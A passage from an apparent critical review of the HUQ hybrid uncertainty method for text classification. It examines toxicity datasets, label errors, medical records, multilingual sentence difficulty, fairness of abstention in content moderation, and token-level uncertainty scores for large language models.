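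It is also unclear why Jigsaw and ImplicitHate would have a large shift. The authors write that they used the original test sets for every dataset except Twitter, but their dataset statistics list no test set for ParaDetox, Jigsaw or ImplicitHate, and they explain there that they split the training data instead. Splitting is common for Jigsaw. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) notes that the original release withheld the test labels and that most published results come from splits of the 159,571 labelled comments. If the split was random, there is no covariate shift, and any difference the classifier found could arise because ELECTRA had been fine-tuned on one part of the data and not the other.

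The pattern is also much weaker for the other versions of HUQ. The rank correlation with the same F1 scores is about −0.3 for HUQ-MD's gains and −0.2 for HUQ-RDE's. HUQ-MD had its second-largest gain on Jigsaw, one of the datasets with the highest F1.

The authors explain the pattern by saying that under a large shift, most errors come from unfamiliar texts, which epistemic scores already handle well. By that reasoning, MD should do well on Amazon, which has the highest F1, but it was a third worse than SR there. DDU alone was also worse than SR on all four datasets with the highest F1. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors attribute the poor results of DDU and RDE on Amazon to ambiguity, which they say probably causes most errors there. That explanation fits the results better, and it would also explain why HUQ gained so little on Amazon, since a second score adds little when nearly all the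 errors are of one kind.

### An earlier study of toxicity and uncertainty

Vazhentsev and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first empirical study of state-of-the-art uncertainty methods for ambiguous text classification tasks such as toxicity detection. Two earlier studies make that claim hard to accept as worded. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) had already tested SR and Monte Carlo dropout on toxic comments with BERT. It found that abstaining raised average accuracy, but that accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell, which an average such as AUC-RC can't show.

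The closer precedent is *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which Vazhentsev and colleagues do not cite. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues tested five uncertainty methods with BERT: the plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, SNGP (which makes a single network more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs), and an ensemble of SNGP networks. They trained and tested the classifiers on about 200,000 Wikipedia discussion comments, then applied them to a million comments from about 50 news sites, which covered different topics and a different period. This is a much more convincing case of covariate shift than a split of one dataset.

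A simulated moderator, who was always right, could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The accuracy of the filter and moderator together is then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{filter accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

where $\alpha$ is here the share of comments reviewed, and review efficiency is the share of those that the filter had misjudged. If a filter is 92% accurate, and a moderator reviews 10% of the comments and finds that 40% of them were misjudged, the combined accuracy is 96%.

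Many sites send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the most uncertain comments, which gave consistently better results on their preferred measure of the combined system and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. But on the news comments, sorting by toxicity caught more errors per review once the moderator could check about 2% of them, although the combined system still did better with uncertainty.

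On the Wikipedia comments, which comments were sent mattered more than which uncertainty method was used. Kivlichan and colleagues scored each method on how well it picked out wrong predictions (higher is better). The plain network scored 0.405 on Wikipedia and 0.358 on the news sites, while the best method scored 0.416 and 0.371. The plain network's uncertainty score was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of toxicity, which ranks comments in the same order as SR. So there was already evidence in 2021 that SR is hard to improve on for toxic comments.

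Kivlichan and colleagues also distinguished data uncertainty from model uncertainty. They captured both in one score by averaging the probabilities over several networks or passes before calculating $p(1-p)$. The new elements in 2023 were the use of density scores on toxicity, the combination of scores by rank, and the wider range of datasets.

### When the label may be wrong

All these results count a prediction as an error if it differs from the recorded label, but the label itself may be wrong. In one published example from Jigsaw, a comment calls another user a moron and tells them to learn to type. ELECTRA classified it as toxic, but the recorded label is neutral. The comment had a higher SR than 93% of the test comments and a higher MD than only 16%, so HUQ treated it as familiar and ambiguous and gave it the full SR rank. Vazhentsev and colleagues present this as HUQ correctly indicating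 a prediction error.

Most moderators would surely agree with the classifier. Reviewing this comment would take a moderator's time and change nothing, yet the benchmark counts the review as a success for HUQ. Vazhentsev, Shelmanov and colleagues note a related danger in their discussion of ethics, which is that mislabelled data can also have low uncertainty. A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes will repeat them with confidence, and the benchmark will count those predictions as correct.

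In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 1.1% of the labels were wrong in the test set of 20 News Groups and 3.9% in a large collection of Amazon reviews. They used software to flag doubtful labels, showed each flagged text to five people, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it.

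Such rates of mislabeling matter little where a classifier makes many errors. ELECTRA misclassified about 26% of held-out Amazon reviews, and wrong labels could explain only a small part of that. On Jigsaw, its predictions differed from the labels on only about 3% of held-out comments. If 1% of Jigsaw's labels were wrong and ELECTRA classified those comments correctly, the wrong labels would account for nearly a third of its recorded errors.

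Twitter is the only dataset for which the authors deliberately built the test set from items on which annotators disagreed, so it should be the best test of a method for ambiguous tasks. With ELECTRA, HUQ improved on its better component by 1.0% with MD and 1.9% with DDU, but was 2.0% worse with RDE. The tuning may partly explain these mixed results. The authors tuned HUQ on part of the training set, which lacked the most disputed tweets, and ELECTRA classified about 98% of held-out training tweets correctly. This left few ambiguous errors from which to learn how much weight to give SR.

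The labels on these tweets are also weak evidence. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, who collected the tweets for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), asked at least three people to mark each one as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither, and kept the majority's answer. According to *HateCheck* (2020), which introduced a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators. High disagreement therefore usually means that two people outvoted one. If the classifier's answer matches the outvoted person's, it counts as an error. Davidson and colleagues found a few tweets where their classifier caught hate speech that the annotators seemed to have missed.

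Scoring a classifier against one label per text can make it look much better than its users would find it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a later Jigsaw dataset to score a toxicity classifier against the stable opinions of individual annotators. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

A benchmark with one label per text can show how well a score predicts whether the classifier's output will differ from that label. This is close to what a site needs when the label is a matter of fact, as in 20 News Groups, where the label is the forum in which a post appeared. HUQ's most convincing gains are on that dataset. When people are evenly divided over a comment, its recorded label could have been either one, so any prediction has about an even chance of counting as an error. Using a score to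 send such comments to moderators will reduce the measured risk, but a moderator may only add one more opinion.

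## Tests on other texts, and what they mean for safe abstention

Researchers have since tried HUQ on medical records and on sentences of varying difficulty. Others have studied abstention in content moderation, without testing HUQ, and found problems that AUC-RC does not measure.

### Medical records

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues introduced HUQ-2 in a study with three main tasks. The first was to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die. The second was to choose one of 363 diagnoses for outpatient visits in a large European city, using nine million records. The third was to assign diagnosis codes to hospital stays, about five per record, from the 50 most common.

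For the first two tasks, they used the normalised AUC-RC, on which random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. They focused on the first half of the curve because a clinic can rarely withhold more than half of its predictions. For the codes, where a prediction can be partly right, they used a similar measure based on F1.

| Score | Mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes (F1) |
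|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (best of three variants) | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| MD | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| RDE | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| HUQ2-MD (HUQ-2 with MD) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| HUQ-RDE | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| HUQ2-RDE (HUQ-2 with RDE) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

On mortality, dropout did slightly better than every hybrid, but it needed 20 passes per record. Over the full curve, HUQ2-MD did better, by 0.69 to 0.67.

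The outpatient result is the most encouraging for HUQ. RDE performed poorly by itself, but combining it with SR raised the score from 0.40 to 0.47, so RDE must have caught errors that SR missed. MD was worse than random on the same records, yet HUQ-MD still matched SR. However, the authors trained only one network on this dataset, so they could not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

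HUQ-2 was not clearly better than the original. Across the three tasks, with MD, RDE and DDU as the epistemic score, it did better in four comparisons, did worse in three and tied in two.

The mortality results also contain an error. SR and entropy should have matched on this two-outcome task, but SR scored 0.38 and entropy scored −0.27. A reversed sign in the entropy calculation would explain the mismatch and would not affect the other scores.

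For the diagnosis codes, Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried withholding individual codes instead of whole records. This raised accuracy a lot. The F1 score improved when they withheld 10% of the codes but dropped sharply when they withheld more, because too many correct codes were lost. HUQ did no better than the plain class probability here, because tuning chose settings that made the two equivalent.

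Results were mixed on five mental-health datasets of 190 to 557 texts each, used to detect depression or anxiety from people's writing. On essays by people with and without depression, HUQ-RDE scored 0.57, RDE 0.55 and SR 0.53. On picture descriptions used to detect anxiety, HUQ-MD scored −0.17, much worse than one of its components, MD, at 0.11. The other component, SR, scored −0.29, and the tuning set was probably too small to show that it was misleading. The spread between training runs was at least 0.15 for all three scores, so this failure is uncertain. The anxiety classifiers had a listed accuracy of 57% or less, so there were few reliable predictions to identify.

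Vazhentsev, Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods can guarantee that a wrong prediction will get a high uncertainty score. They also note that the hybrid scores need labelled validation data, and that they did not test large language models.

### Sentence difficulty in several languages

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested HUQ outside the original group in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, although they thank Panchenko, Shelmanov and Vazhentsev for comments on drafts. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Their HUQ-MD formula is the weighted average of the two ranks, without the three cases.

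HUQ-MD ranked errors well on held-out sentences from the same collection. Its normalised AUC-RC was 0.47 in English and 0.63 in French, compared with 0.31 and 0.26 for SR. These differences are less certain than they look, because SR's results varied by about 0.3 across the five rounds of training and testing. Khallaf and Sharoff considered MD the most consistent method overall.

HUQ-MD was poorly calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In English, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.39 for HUQ-MD and 0.15 for SR.

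Most of that gap comes from the use of ranks. Khallaf and Sharoff converted each uncertainty score to a confidence by rescaling it to between 0 and 1 and subtracting the result from 1. Ranks are spread evenly, so the average confidence is about 0.5 however good the classifier is. The English classifier was right about 89% of the time, a difference of 0.39. The gap doesn't affect the order of a moderator's queue, but a site can't read a HUQ score as the probability of an error. To use a rule such as "review anything with a 20% chance of being wrong", the site would first need to convert scores to probabilities using labelled data.

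Khallaf and Sharoff then applied the classifier to other kinds of text: encyclopedia articles for adults and children, some in languages absent from the training data, and Spanish news articles with simplified versions. The table gives the gain in F1, in percentage points, from withholding the most uncertain 15% of predictions. The dropout column shows the variant that averages the class probabilities over 20 passes.

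| Test texts | Dropout | SR | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedias | 4.64 | 2.56 | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.85 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.98 | 2.64 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Catalan encyclopedias | 2.61 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| Spanish news | 2.78 | −0.16 | −3.13 | −2.28 |

HUQ-MD did worse than SR on four of the five sets. (The Spanish news set has only 334 sentences, and its results varied by six points or more.) This is a problem for HUQ, because an epistemic score is supposed to help with unfamiliar texts. HUQ-MD may have done worse because distance no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones when nearly all the test texts are far from the training data.

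HUQ-MD was also slower relative to SR than in the 2023 timings. It took 5.8 seconds per round of testing, compared with 1.6 for SR and 21.1 for dropout.

### Which groups benefit from abstention

Jones and colleagues also explain how abstention can fail the worst-served group. Their toxic-comment experiment, which showed mixed results for that group, divided comments by label and by whether they mentioned Christianity, since a classifier may learn to associate such mentions with one label.

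Their explanation uses the margin, which is the classifier's confidence if a prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. If the classifier withholds every prediction with confidence below $\tau$, the accuracy on the rest is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + P(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, accuracy is 84% without abstention and 96% with $\tau = 1$. In a group with an average margin of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the more confident predictions are wrong more often. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, more abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or higher, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

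Abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when accuracy rises in every group. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Accuracy was then similar across groups even before any abstention, and abstention improved it in the worst group too. This method requires a group label for each training text, which a site often lacks.

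HUQ includes SR, so it may have the same problem. Adding MD could help a badly served group if its comments look unfamiliar, because more of them would go to moderators. It would not help if the training data contain many of the group's comments with biased labels. In 2023, Vazhentsev, Shelmanov and colleagues warned about stereotyped data as well as mislabelled data. If annotators had regularly marked harmless remarks about a religion as toxic, HUQ would score those remarks as familiar and clear, and moderators would see them last.

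### Contested comments and costly mistakes

A site might want moderators to see the comments that people disagree about, or those where an automatic decision is likely to be a serious mistake. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found that these aims can require different scores.

Yadav tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 comments from news sites. The dataset records the share of human raters who called each comment toxic, so a comment is most contested when that share is 50%. Yadav measured uncertainty by how close the model's toxicity probability was to 50%, which ranks comments in the same order as SR. The model was no less confident on the most contested quarter of the comments. The AUROC, the chance that a contested comment gets a higher uncertainty score than an uncontested one, was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

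Specialist toxicity classifiers were better at finding contested comments. On 435 comments that all the models had scored, the four specialists had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 for two general models. Three of the specialists had trained on this dataset, and the fourth, which had not, had the lowest AUROC of the four. So SR may track disagreement reasonably well in a fine-tuned classifier of the kind HUQ uses, at least on comments like its training data.

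Yadav's costs show why the two aims differ. Leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a moderator's review costs 0.5. The share of raters who call a comment toxic serves as the probability that it is toxic. If half of them do, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending this most contested kind of comment to a moderator saves nothing. If one rater in six calls a comment toxic, leaving it and removing it both have an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33.

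With these costs, sending moderators the comments whose predicted probability of being toxic was nearest 50% worked better than choosing at random, but mainly because the model was badly calibrated. When the model gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is fairly close to the one-in-six probability at which a review saves the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments nearest 50% was slightly worse than random. Ranking comments by the expected cost of the automatic decision worked better.

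HUQ's tuning counts every error equally, whether the filter deletes a harmless comment or leaves a threat online. A site that considers one of these errors much worse would have to change the loss used in tuning, and probably the aleatoric score too.

A single model's confidence may not be enough to find contested comments. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five copies of a language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. A score based on the copies' decisions and the similarity of their stated reasons had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding contested posts, compared with 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence. The method needs five generated answers per post, which would be expensive for a busy site.

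Training on disagreement can make a classifier less confident without making it more accurate. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. They focused on boundary cases, where the annotators agreed that a post was harmful but split over whether it was hateful or merely offensive. A BERT classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.710 when it was wrong about these posts. A version with a separate output for each annotator had an average confidence of 0.495 when wrong, but it was less accurate on boundary cases (55.3% versus 59.5%).

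Lower confidence could be enough for abstention, and Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using it to flag posts for human review. This would improve the choice of posts to review only if confidence fell more on wrong predictions than on right ones, and they report the drop only for the wrong ones.

None of these four moderation studies tested HUQ. Their results apply most directly to SR and similar scores, and it is unclear how much adding an epistemic score would change the results.

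### From labels to generated text

Shelmanov has also worked on large language models, which produce text instead of choosing a label. A 2025 conference tutorial by Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, covers why methods developed for classification "might fall short in text generation". One difficulty is that a correct answer can have many wordings, and the model may give each one a low probability even if their combined probability is close to 1.

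MD also performed poorly. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, suggests averaging the internal representations of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, then measuring MD as the distance from this average to the centre of the training data. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that using this distance to choose which answers to withhold was usually no better than choosing at random. Shelmanov is the last-named author of that paper.

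Their alternative measures the distance of each token separately:

1. Collect answers that are known to be good, and find the centre and spread of their token representations at each layer of the model.
2. For a new answer, calculate the MD of every token at every layer. In the better version, subtract the token's distance to a general background dataset.
3. Average the distances over the answer, which gives one number per layer.
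4. Use a linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, to turn these numbers into one uncertainty score.

The authors used HUQ to combine this score with the probability of the whole answer, and compared it with a simpler method that adds the probability to the regression as another input. They tested both methods on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

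With Llama, the simpler method did better when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Its average rank among 14 methods was 2.94, compared with 3.44 for HUQ (lower is better). When the test dataset was left out of training, HUQ did better, with an average rank of 1.71 among eight methods, compared with 3.00 for the simpler method. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no training, came second with 2.29. HUQ's lead over it came mostly from two of the five test datasets, science questions and a broad multiple-choice exam, and the two methods were close on the other three.

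HUQ's original rationale matters less in this version. The regression learns directly from the quality of past answers, so its output no longer measures only unfamiliarity. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues say only that HUQ "empirically combines multiple uncertainty scores". The method still adds only 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers and compare them add 315% to 700%.

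Shelmanov and his co-authors make modest claims about safety. They present the tutorial as a way to help developers deploy "safer, more trustworthy" systems. In the token-level paper, they advise care when using the method on tasks unlike its training data and warn that it may flag safe, accurate text as uncertain. They add that uncertainty scores can help detect harmful output, but that this was not their focus.
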